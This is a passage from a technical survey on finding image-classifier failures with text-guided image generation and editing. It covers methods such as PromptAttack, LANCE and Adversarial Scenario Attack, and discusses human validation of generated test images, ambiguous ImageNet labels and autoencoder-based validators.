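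A search over sentences produces a readable description of the failure along with the picture, while a search over latent codes produces a picture and a few hundred numbers that people can't interpret. Anyone can test the description by generating a hundred more pictures from the same sentence with fresh random noise and measuring the classifier's error rate on that kind of scene. The test also exposes hidden perturbations, because a pixel pattern that happens to fool the classifier in one picture is unlikely to reappear in pictures made from different noise. Like the genetic algorithms, these methods need only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. They don't need the generator's latent codes either, so they work with commercial image generators that keep those codes private.

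*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022), an early example, describes a program that generates many pictures of a class and groups the ones the classifier gets wrong. A captioning model then describes each group, for instance as a fly in focus on a yellow flower. Each caption is a hypothesis about what causes the failures, and the program tests it by generating new pictures from the caption and measuring the classifier's error rate on them.

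### Combinations of words from fixed lists

Plain prompts rarely produce unusual scenes. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generated 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car." and used CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. An even spread would put 1% of the pictures in each combination, but at least one combination had less than 0.01%. When the prompts named the combinations, each had at least 0.5%.

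Their method, PromptAttack, therefore fills in a template. For minivans, the template had slots for the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible sentences. The program tested 1,230 of them, chosen so that every combination of values for any three of the five slots occurred at least once. With 16 pictures per sentence, this required about 20,000 pictures, compared with 300,000 for testing every sentence.

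The program scores a sentence by the classifier's median confidence over the sentence's 16 pictures. A low median for "minivan" suggests an error, and a high median for some other class shows what the classifier mistakes the minivan for. Metzen and colleagues use the median because a few pictures that don't show a minivan hardly affect it. If most of the pictures don't show one, the median doesn't help, and they admit they can't reliably detect this without a person checking.

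One of the sentences they found was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". The classifier VGG16 labelled 25% of the pictures generated from it "snowplow". A ViT-B/16 did so for 300 out of 1,000, but made no such consistent mistake when only one detail was changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowy forests and orange paint are more common in photographs of snowplows, and that a rear view hides whether there is a plough. ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% of the same pictures "snowplow", which is good evidence that most of them do show minivans. The classifiers also made this mistake on some real photographs that matched the description.

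A similar search over descriptions of people found that, for some descriptions of old African men, a classifier labelled up to 25% of the pictures "ape".

*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a genetic algorithm that recombines the words of successful prompts, instead of covering the descriptions evenly. Each prompt described an animal, using a template filled from lists of words for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewpoint. A prompt's fitness was the share of its pictures that the classifier got wrong, plus a small bonus when CLIP found that the pictures matched the animal's name. ResNet101 misclassified 84.7% of the pictures that the commercial generator Midjourney made from the resulting prompts, compared with 4.1% for plain prompts and 36.5% for random words from the same lists.

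Many of these errors are on images that are not in-distribution. Among the most successful prompts, 61% made the animal green and 38% put clothes on it. Fog (46%) and stretching (53%) are more plausible, and an image search for such conditions also found photographs that ResNet101 misclassified.

Ten volunteers rated, from 1 to 10, how clearly the pictures showed the intended animal. The average was 8.1 with the bonus from CLIP and 3.3 without it, so the bonus was essential. A search over words can drift away from the requested class, just as a search over latent codes can.

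### Editing the caption of a photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from real photographs. A captioning model describes each photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from a photo to a painting). A filter removes changes too close to the class name. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to fit the new caption, in a way meant to leave the rest unchanged.

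LANCE chooses its edits without using the classifier's answers, then measures how much accuracy falls across all the edited photographs. Its results are easier to interpret than an attack success rate because the photographs weren't selected for being misclassified.

Prabhu and colleagues tested classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. Accuracy on the edited images fell by 5.8 percentage points for ResNet-50, 6.4 for ViT-B, 4.2 for ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP. Changing the background affected the classifiers' confidence most. The program also groups similar edits to find patterns within a class. The groups showed, for example, that ResNet-50's recognition of dog sleds depends on the breed of dog. In one picture, replacing huskies with schnauzers caused an error.

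As a control, Prabhu and colleagues ran the photographs through the same generator with their captions unchanged. Accuracy moved by at most 0.4 points, so regenerating a picture is harmless in itself. But the control pictures stayed much closer to the originals than the edited ones did, so the control can't rule out damage that occurs only when the generator has to change something. Wrong labels could also explain a large part of a drop of 4 to 8 points, since people who rated a sample of the edited pictures thought that about 5% no longer fitted the original label.

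### Adversarial Scenario Attack

The methods of 2022 to 2024 used fixed word lists or small language models, and image generators that have since improved greatly. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, September 2026) introduced Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), in which a language model responds to the classifier's outputs. ASA uses Gemma 4 E4B as the language model, which can also read images, and FLUX.2 [klein] to edit photographs according to written instructions.

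ASA takes a photograph $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for an instruction $p$ that turns it into a misclassified picture $x_p$. It scores each instruction by the margin

$$J(p) = \max_{c \neq y} F_c(x_p) - F_y(x_p),$$

where $F_c$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$. This is the fitness used by Maryam and colleagues with the sign reversed, so a positive value means an error. ASA may query the classifier at most 100 times per photograph. Each round goes as follows:

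1. The language model sees the photograph, its label and the results so far. It proposes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the material or colour of surfaces. Its instructions forbid it to name another class, replace the object or ask for unnatural damage.
2. The editor applies each edit separately to the original photograph.
3. The classifier scores the three pictures. If it gets one wrong, the language model compares that picture with the original and judges whether the main object is still the same and whether the edit is plausible. If the picture passes, the search ends. If not, the language model writes a short explanation, which goes into the record for the next round.
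4. The program marks the edit with the highest margin as the winner and the other two as losers. In the next round, the language model proposes more specific versions of the winner and avoids features that the losers had in common.
5. A greedy step combines edits. It starts from the best one so far and adds the others in order of their scores, keeping an addition only if the margin rises. It carries the best combination into the next round.

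Suppose the photograph shows a school bus. Heavy fog gives a margin of −0.30, a snowy field −0.45 and muddy paint −0.60. The greedy step first tries fog and a snowy field together. If the margin rises to −0.10, it keeps the pair and tries adding mud. If that lowers the margin to −0.15, it drops the mud and carries the foggy, snowy scene into the next round.

The search makes five queries in the first round and six to eight in each later round, so the query limit allows about 13 to 17 rounds. Most successful searches were much shorter. The table compares the results on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with those of the best of four earlier attacks under the same limit.

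| Classifier | ASA success rate (%) | Average queries per success | Best earlier attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 9.1 | 82.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2 | 13.8 | 49.4 |
| Swin | 89.3 | 12.8 | 23.9 |
| DeiT | 88.0 | 11.7 | 26.6 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9 | 11.2 | 32.1 |
| MambaVision | 77.9 | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on perturbed images | 95.9 | 7.8 | 44.3 |
| Inception-v3, trained on perturbed images | 97.7 | 6.1 | 52.8 |

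ASA succeeds more often than the earlier attacks, as expected, because it can replace everything behind the object, while they mostly make small changes to pixels. It succeeded most often against the two classifiers trained to resist perturbations, which suggests that such training gives little protection against changes of scene. But both classifiers are old designs and may be weaker in general.

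Despite its instructions, the language model named another ImageNet class in 0.9% to 6.5% of its edits. Such an edit can put a second object in the picture, as NatADiff's joint prompts sometimes did. Song, Go and Jung therefore count an attack as failed when the classifier predicts a class named in the edit. This rule doesn't cover objects that the edit never mentions but may lead the editor to draw, such as a snowplow in a "snowy road depot".

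The success rates also combine all three types of edit. Changing the background or adding fog can produce an ordinary photograph, but changing an object's surface can produce something like a shark with tartan skin, which is valid but out of distribution.

### Reusing a description

If a description captures a real weakness, it should cause errors on other photographs of the same class. Song, Go and Jung tested this by applying the edits that ASA had found, unchanged, to 21,500 new photographs, 50 from each of 430 classes. The table shows the error rates of six of the classifiers.

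| Edits found by attacking | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | Vision Mamba | MambaVision | Inception-v3, trained on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 49.5 | 33.8 | 36.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 58.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 50.1 | 34.6 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 32.1 | 57.8 |
| Vision Mamba | 47.3 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 30.7 | 55.6 |

Song, Go and Jung conclude that the classifiers have reusable weaknesses to particular natural changes. The error rates are high, but they hardly depend on which classifier was attacked to find the edits. Vision Mamba did slightly better on the edits found by attacking it than on the other two sets. The edits may expose weaknesses that all these classifiers share, or almost any large edit may cause about this many errors.

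The error rates on the same photographs before editing and after a neutral edit, like the control in LANCE, would help to decide between these explanations, but neither is reported. The rate before editing was probably substantial, since ResNet50 got 24% of unaltered images wrong in the tests by Dunn, Hanu and colleagues. Song, Go and Jung compare ASA only with simpler versions of itself. Without the three types of edit, the feedback and the greedy step, the average error rate over 11 classifiers was still 27% to 31%, compared with 42% to 44% for the full method. Even this gap may overstate the difference, because a class for which a method found no edit counts as 50 failures, and the simplest version more often found none. The search probably does find edits that cause more errors than average, but it adds much less than 40 to 50 percentage points to the error rate.

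The edited pictures themselves also fooled classifiers that ASA had not attacked, between 31% and 63% of the time. Most of the reused edits had lower success rates, though the two tests used different photographs.

Zhu and colleagues took 50 prompts they had optimised with Midjourney and gave them to other text-to-image models. ResNet101 misclassified 93% of the new Midjourney images, 78% of those from DALL·E 2, 73% from Stable Diffusion and 63% from DALL·E 3, so the errors can't all be due to a quirk of one generator. The lower error rates with the other generators may be due partly to such quirks and partly to differences in how closely the generators follow a prompt. The test had no random prompts for the other generators, so it doesn't show how much of their error rates the optimised words account for.

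### When the picture doesn't match the words

A description is useful only if the generated image matches it. If the description says "foggy" but the generator leaves out the fog, the program will still record the classifier's success or failure as a result for a foggy scene. If the generator adds the fog but also changes the color of the bus, the classifier's error may have nothing to do with fog.

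Both problems are common. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image editors on simple tasks with a single right answer, such as recolouring one triangle or moving a shape. The best editor scored 17.1 out of 100, and FLUX.2-klein-9B, from the same family as the editor in ASA, scored 3.5. Some outputs left out the edit. Others changed far more than the task required, typically at least 50 times the intended area when that area was very small. The scores don't carry over to ASA, because these tests used flat shapes and required nearly exact colours, which is much stricter than asking for fog. But unrequested changes make it harder to tell why a classifier failed.

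The raters of LANCE's pictures found something similar with an older generator. They gave background edits the lowest marks for following the instruction, 3.3 out of 5, partly because the program sometimes altered the wrong region. Background edits also affected classifiers most, and some of that effect may come from changes the caption didn't mention. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a method for testing networks against written requirements, fine-tunes its generators because prompting a text-to-image model with a requirement alone did not reliably produce matching pictures.

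Metzen and colleagues measured how the choice and settings of the image generator affect a search. They built classifiers with a deliberate weakness on one combination, such as red vans in a forest, and checked whether PromptAttack ranked that combination first among 100. The search worked much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with two newer versions, which followed the prompts less closely. Cutting the number of denoising steps to five made the pictures visibly worse but did little harm to the search. Showing what the prompt described therefore mattered more for finding weaknesses than looking good.

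A program can check the edits directly. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a detector and a segmentation model to mark the region that should change, then measures whether the differences in colour and structure fall mostly inside it. For a change of background, one could instead require the object to stay the same. That wouldn't work for ASA's surface edits, which are supposed to change the object.

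### A language model that judges its own proposals

ASA uses the same language model, Gemma, to propose the edits and to approve the resulting pictures. If Gemma wrongly classes an altered typewriter as still a typewriter, it may both propose the change and accept the picture. Gemma also checks only the pictures that the classifier got wrong, which are the ones most likely to no longer show the labeled object.

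Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, another method that rewrites captions, show how large this selection effect can be. People agreed with the intended label for 299 of 300 randomly chosen pictures, but for only 82.7% of a sample that ResNet18 had misclassified. (The two figures don't fit together well. ResNet18 got 53% of all the pictures wrong, so about 9% of a random sample should have been invalid, not 0.3%.)

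Repeated attempts make it more likely that the judge will accept an invalid picture. If it accepts one in 20 invalid pictures, a search that produces ten of them has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted. Song, Go and Jung use this judge, along with automatic scores for image quality and similarity to the original, to support their claim that their pictures are natural. A sharp, attractive picture can still show the wrong object, so these scores can't replace people's labels.

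### Scenes that nobody proposes

A search that finds no errors doesn't show that the classifier is safe, because it covers only the scenes that a person or program described. ASA doesn't vary the viewpoint or the object's pose. Yet Alcorn and colleagues found that pose alone can cause many errors, and the minivan's description included a rear view. Metzen and colleagues add that some groups of pictures, such as those with the same geometric layout, are hard to describe in words. The search also can't find errors on groups of people that the generator can't draw.

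Letting a language model choose the scenes widens the range of scenes tested but also introduces the model's biases. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) tests this approach on image recognisers with built-in weaknesses. Its program proposes a feature that the recogniser might depend on, generates pictures with and without it, and revises the proposal if the scores don't differ as expected. The program did worse when the weakness contradicted common associations, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. Li and colleagues think the language model's biases are the likely reason.

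They also built ten recognisers that each depended on two features. When a recogniser needed both features, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, the program identified both in 80% of cases. When either feature was enough, it identified both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first. ASA also stops at its first success, so the description it returns may be one of several that would have worked.

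## Whether people agree on the label and find the image real

An image made from scratch has no labelled original, so a person has to check whether it shows the requested class. RiskyDiff's conformity term and ASA's language model only partly replace this check.

People can judge what an image shows and whether it looks real. Whether the classifier is right depends only on what the image shows. The two judgements are separate, since people can easily recognise a dog in an obviously edited picture.

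### How apparent errors shrink

When a classifier disagrees with the requested label, the image may be invalid, or it may be valid but show another class, such as a requested 5 that people read as a 6. The attack success rate is supposed to measure only the cases where the image shows the requested class and the classifier gets it wrong.

Suppose a search produces 100 images and the classifier's label differs from the requested class on 90 of them. People find that 20 of the 90 are invalid and 15 show another class. The attack success rate is 90%, but the search's yield of real errors on the requested class is only 55%. If the ten images that the classifier got right are all valid and show the requested class, the classifier failed on 55 of the 65 valid images of that class that the search found, or 85%.

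The 15 images of another class may still include classifier errors. If people see a 6 and the classifier also answered 6, it was right. If it answered 8, it made a real error, though not on the class the search intended. Relabeling these images would keep such errors, while discarding the images loses them.

The share of real errors also tends to fall as classifiers improve. Let $r$ be the share of a generator's images that don't show the requested class, and let $e$ be the classifier's error rate on the rest. If the classifier disagrees with the request on all the faulty images, the share of apparent errors that are real is

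$$\frac{(1-r)\,e}{(1-r)\,e + r}.$$

With $r = 0.05$, this is 79% for a classifier that misclassifies one image in five, but only 16% for one that misclassifies one in a hundred. The formula applies to images drawn at random, and a search changes both rates. But Riccio and Tonella found the same pattern in an earlier study of searches, where the images that a good classifier misclassified were more often invalid than those that a poor one did.

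### Five test generators and 220 assessors

In 2022, Riccio and Tonella compared five programs that generate test images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore brightens the image or covers parts of it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. SINVAD searches latent codes. Feature Perturbations adjusts a generator's activations, as Dunn, Hanu and colleagues did. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that control its shape, and converts it back into pixels.

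Each program produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. All but DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet. The intended class was the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and pizza for ImageNet. In total, 220 crowd workers labelled the images, two per image, and could answer that an image showed no digit or no real object. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two workers disagreed about validity.

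| Dataset | Program | Images on which both people agreed (%) | Valid images among those (%) | Valid images that showed the intended class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 | 81 | 92 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 96 | 100 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94 | 99 | 54 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96 | 100 | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 | 77 | 79 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73 | 96 | 50 |
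| SVHN | SINVAD | 74 | 90 | 9 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75 | 81 | 46 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 50 | 60 | 83 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SINVAD's results on house numbers show that validity alone can be misleading. People judged 90% of the images they agreed about to be valid, but few of these were still 5s. Of 100 apparent errors, only about six were valid images of a 5 that the classifier had misclassified. The rest included convincing pictures of other digits, such as a 1. On MNIST, over 40% of the valid images from each of the two programs that use generative models also no longer showed the intended digit. The GAN attack by Song and colleagues kept the requested digit much more often.

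All 20 pizza images from Feature Perturbations passed both checks, while only about five of SINVAD's 20 did. Both programs used BigGAN, but Riccio and Tonella think the results differ because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training and SINVAD does not. Each program was tested on only 20 images of one class, so this is weak evidence about the other 999 classes.

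DLFuzz usually adds only faint noise to the house numbers, so people should still have read nearly every 5 as a 5, but they did so for only half of the valid images. Small changes may have accumulated, or the photographs may have been hard to read from the start, since many are blurred and include neighbouring digits. People in the study were not given unaltered house numbers to label, so the photographs could also explain some of the low figures for the other programs.

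Riccio and Tonella also ran two automated validators, programs that check whether an image resembles the training data. These accepted 84% of the images and matched people's judgments 78% of the time. A program that accepted every image would have matched them more often, because people accepted about 90% of the images on which they agreed with one another. The validators also can't detect a change of class, because a well-formed 1 resembles the training data as much as a well-formed 5 does.

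### Better generators still lose many images

Maryam and colleagues had 364 people check the results of their genetic search on variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models. The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes. Each entry below gives the number of misclassified images, then how many of those were valid, then how many showed the intended class. The figures are for the larger of the two noise settings, with 100 starting images per generator and task.

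| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| SVHN | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

The searches produced 1,104 apparent errors in total. Of these, 687 were valid and 363, about a third, showed the intended class. The validity figures look worse than those in Riccio and Tonella's study partly because an image on which two people disagreed stays in the total here and counts as not valid. Counted this way, 67% of SINVAD's house-number images would have been valid instead of 90%.

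A more capable generator does not always give more reliable labels. The diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, did much better than the others on photographs of objects but worst on digits. Only four of the 95 apparent errors it produced on house numbers passed both checks. Maryam and colleagues, who had fine-tuned it briefly on each dataset, suggest that small, simple images give it too little detail to work with.

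Results also varied between classes. With the same diffusion model and classifier, people still saw a pizza in 86% of the valid pizza images, but a teddy bear in only 56% of the valid teddy bear images. The survey design may explain some of the loss. It offered people the intended class and the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often, so a person who was unsure about an odd-looking bear could choose one of the classifier's usual mistakes. Letting people type their own labels would avoid this, but someone would then have to match those labels to the class list.

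Maryam and colleagues found no consistent sign that a larger noise step damages more images. When they raised the step, the diffusion model's usable errors rose from 29 to 37 on CIFAR-10 and fell from 65 to 63 on pizzas. The intended class and the limits on the codes may have kept the larger steps from doing more damage.

### Whether an edited photograph passes as real

Many attacks aim to produce images that nobody would suspect of being altered. Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER to test whether they succeed. Under its definition, an attack starts from a photograph that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attack succeeds if, after the change, most people still give that label, the classifier gives a different one, and people rate the image as about equally real.

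SCOOTER tests the last of these conditions. Each participant rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). To take part, people had to pass a colour vision test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. After further attention checks, 346 complete sets of ratings remained.

An ordinary significance test can't show that altered and unaltered images look alike, because a small study may miss a difference. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference of more than 0.2 points between the average scores of altered and unaltered images. They chose 0.2 by drawing random subsets of the participants in their first three experiments and measuring how much the average score for unaltered photographs varied between them.

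All six attacks failed. The first three in the table change colours, and the others use diffusion models. The last column gives the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images as input.

| Attack | Success against the classifier (%) | People's average for unaltered photographs | People's average for altered images | GPT-4o's average for altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
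| SemanticAdv | 14 | 0.92 | −1.06 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | 31 | 0.92 | −1.67 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92 | 1.03 | −1.69 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | 45 | 1.00 | −1.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | 8 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 0.50 |
| ACA | 43 | 0.72 | −1.16 | −0.63 |

Even for AdvPP, people's two average ratings differed by 1.1 points, more than five times the margin. AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the unaltered photographs, which got lower ratings than in the other four experiments. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how well its images pass as real. Their own figures suggest a trade-off, since the attacks that fooled the classifier more often tended to look more altered, but six attacks are too few to establish whether the two are related.

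GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the unaltered photographs and negative ratings to about 90% or more of the images from four of the attacks. But it gave negative ratings to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's, which were also the hardest for people to spot. Only its negative ratings are therefore useful evidence. Rating almost 3,000 images with GPT-4o would cost about $5, compared with roughly $290 for a study with people, so it makes sense as a first screen. Automatic measures of image quality were less reliable. Together, they ranked Natural Color Fool best, although people found that attack the easiest to spot.

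An earlier study got a very different result for one of these attacks. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) introduced cAdv, which recolours parts of a photograph, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. They showed people an altered and an unaltered version for three seconds and asked which was realistic. People chose the altered one 43% to 48% of the time, depending on the settings, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

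Two differences may explain this. SCOOTER's participants had studied examples of edited images and could look for as long as they liked. SCOOTER also used a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes than were needed to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 that Bhattad and colleagues attacked. The results may both be right if the smaller changes went unnoticed at a glance and the larger ones were visible on inspection.

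SCOOTER's results therefore apply to edited photographs that fool one hardened classifier. SCOOTER leaves out images made from scratch, which might look more natural than photographs recoloured by an attack. Participants also rated how altered an image looked without naming what it showed, so the study doesn't measure how often the original label still applied. This omission matters most for ACA, which, according to Fazlija and colleagues, produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

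### Why an altered look can still make a fair test

Testing whether a classifier can recognise a dog requires a picture in which people plainly see a dog. An odd tint or an over-smooth background doesn't change the correct label. Riccio and Tonella also distinguish recognisability from realism, noting that a digitally altered dog can be recognisable but extremely unrealistic.

Many of DeepXplore's digits have grey backgrounds, while every MNIST digit has a black one, and the automated validators rejected most of them. Yet people accepted 81% of the digits they agreed about, and 92% of those were still 5s. Software that reads handwritten forms will eventually have to process grey paper, so this weakness is worth knowing about even though MNIST contains no such images.

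Real photographs don't always look real to people. On SCOOTER's scale, unaltered ImageNet pictures averaged between 0.6 and 1.0 out of 2. Many are old, small and badly lit. Fazlija and colleagues therefore compare an altered image with the collection it came from rather than with an ideal photograph, so a blurry result can pass if the originals are blurry too.

An artificial look becomes a problem when it causes the error. If a generator gives all its dogs waxy fur and the classifier mistakes them for statues, the error may never occur on real photographs. Running the classifier on other images from the same generator helps show whether the look is the cause. If it recognises most waxy dogs but fails on those lying in snow, the snow is a better explanation than the fur.

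How much realism matters also depends on who will use the images. A spammer only needs people to understand the picture. A company that wants to know how well its classifier will do on customers' holiday photographs has little use for pictures of a blue road or a green horse.

### Photographs with more than one right answer

SCOOTER's definition requires exactly one correct label because otherwise an attacker could claim success by moving the classifier from one right answer to another. Many ImageNet photographs would fail that requirement. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 31,250 validation images of 625 classes and found that 38% showed objects from several classes and 4% showed none.

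When a photograph shows several objects, its recorded label is often arbitrary. Volkov and colleagues explain that the label usually comes from the search query that first retrieved the picture, and that query may not name the most prominent object. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. The team's annotators first tried to label everything visible, but gave up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. They now label what stands out at first sight.

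Some ImageNet classes overlap, so even a careful annotator cannot always choose a single correct label. "Notebook computer" and "laptop" are separate classes, though Kisel and colleagues treat them as interchangeable. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that "race car" and "car wheel" are also separate classes but often appear in the same photograph. It also describes groups of duplicate photographs in which each copy has a different label. A classifier gives identical images the same answer, so its answer will be marked wrong for at least one copy in each group.

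If a classifier labels a generated image of a race car "car wheel", comparing that label with the prompt will record an error that no person would. Letting people choose several labels for each image and accepting any of them would prevent this, but such a rule can be too generous. Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct when an image shows none of the classes, which slightly raises accuracy for all classifiers. For generated images, it is better to leave those cases out.

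The generator and the classifier may also have learned different meanings for the same class. A text-to-image model works from the class name, while the classifier learned the class from ImageNet's photographs, and Volkov and colleagues found that the original names often misdescribe those photographs. If most photographs of a class show something slightly different from its name, the labelling can cause an error in which the classifier applies the class as it was trained to, but its answer matches neither the class given to the generator nor the judgment of the people who check the picture.

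Kisel and colleagues found some evidence that classifiers learn quirks in a dataset's labels. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%, but left EVA-02, the best of the classifiers trained on ImageNet, at about 90%. On photographs that show a single class and were originally mislabeled, GPT-4o gave the corrected label 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. EVA-02 is the better classifier overall, so its lower score on these photographs suggests it had learned some of ImageNet's mistakes.

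People aren't a perfect standard either. When Kisel and colleagues had annotators review images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, or added it to their own, in about half of the cases. These annotators were trained, and the images were difficult. Two crowd workers who look at a generated snake or terrier for a few seconds will do worse, and if they share a misconception, they can agree on the wrong label.

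### How serious a mistake is

An attack success rate counts a husky labelled as a malamute the same as a husky labelled as a toaster. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined how much this matters for real photographs. Five of the researchers reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes that a very large classifier made on about 20,000 ImageNet images with several accepted labels each. They settled disagreements by discussion, and judged what belonged to a class mainly by its validation photographs rather than the dictionary meaning of its name.

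Reviewers removed 298 of the 676 apparent errors, or 44%, because the classifier was right, the case was unclear or the recorded label was faulty. In one picture, the classifier labelled a plain yellow car "taxi". A reviewer recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate.

Vasudevan and colleagues then graded the 378 real mistakes. They counted a mistake as major if a person who understood the classes would find it obviously wrong, and 41% were major. So fewer than a quarter of the original 676 were both real and major. Most of the rest were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of white dog. They attributed 14% of the real mistakes to misleading context, as when the classifier labeled an image of a desk, a mouse and a monitor "desktop computer" although no computer was there. The shark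 on sand that the classifier labels a whale would belong in this group.

Review would probably overturn even more of the apparent classifier errors on generated images than on real photographs, because the generator also makes mistakes. Methods that choose a wrong class similar to the true one, such as NatADiff's untargeted attack, also tend to produce minor classification mistakes.

Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, propose counting an error only when the classifier's answer is unrelated to what the image shows. Labelling a mug "turnip" would count as an error, but labelling it "cup" would not. They tried this on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose list of labels they didn't know, so they couldn't make an exact comparison. They altered 400 photographs with perturbation attacks on four other classifiers. One person then compared the service's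 answers, up to ten per image, with the true class. An attack counted as successful only if none of the answers was related to the true class.

With the strongest attack, the general labels from Google's service were unrelated to the true class for 35% of the images, and its object detector failed on 62.5%. For the unaltered photographs, the rates were 9.75% and 31.5%, so about half of the apparent successes against the object detector could have occurred without an attack. The tests of NatADiff and of ASA's reused edits had no such baseline. However, the results on Google's service depend on one person's judgment of what counts as related.

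Zhao, Dang and Larson accept that the right threshold depends on the use. The service labelled one of their images, a cup of espresso, as "tableware", which is correct for the cup but a serious error if the coffee is what matters. Someone who wants to hide from automated systems that a photograph was taken at home gains nothing when "bedroom" becomes "living room", because both labels suggest a home. Similarity can also hide dangerous mistakes. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may be close together in any list of classes, so an app for foragers that confuses them makes only a minor mistake by this measure, even though someone who eats the mushroom could be seriously harmed.

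## Measuring membership in the distribution and distance from the training images

People can tell whether a picture shows a shark and whether it looks real, but they can't judge by eye how probable it is under a particular data distribution, or search a million training photographs for a similar one. Researchers therefore use programs to score how well an image fits the distribution and to measure how far it is from the nearest training image.

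These two measurements pull against each other because both rely on the same training images. Suppose someone estimates the data distribution by placing a small bell-shaped bump of probability on each of the $N$ training images $x_i$ and averaging the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\,e^{-c\|x-x_i\|^2}.$$

For an image far from every training image, the nearest training image contributes almost the whole sum, so $-\log \hat p(x)$ is roughly $c$ times the squared distance to that image, plus a constant. Under this estimate, being improbable is the same as being far from the training data, so a filter that removes improbable images also removes every distant one. A useful model has to generalise. After training on sharks in water and other animals on sand, it should assign a reasonably high probability to a shark on sand, but this is hard to check where there are no data.

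### Validators based on reconstruction

An autoencoder trained to compress and rebuild the training images usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. The two validators that Riccio and Tonella compared with people's judgements, DAIV and SelfOracle, both use this effect. Each trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training set and rejects images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. They differ mainly in how they set the threshold for rejection.

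DAIV comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel, and the score is the probability density of the original image under those values. To set the threshold, the tester needs a second dataset of images that are the same size but show unrelated things. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothes, and for house numbers they used the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. The program tries many thresholds on the two datasets together and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

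$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The chosen thresholds rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothes. For house numbers, they rejected 2.4% of the real ones and accepted 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 images.

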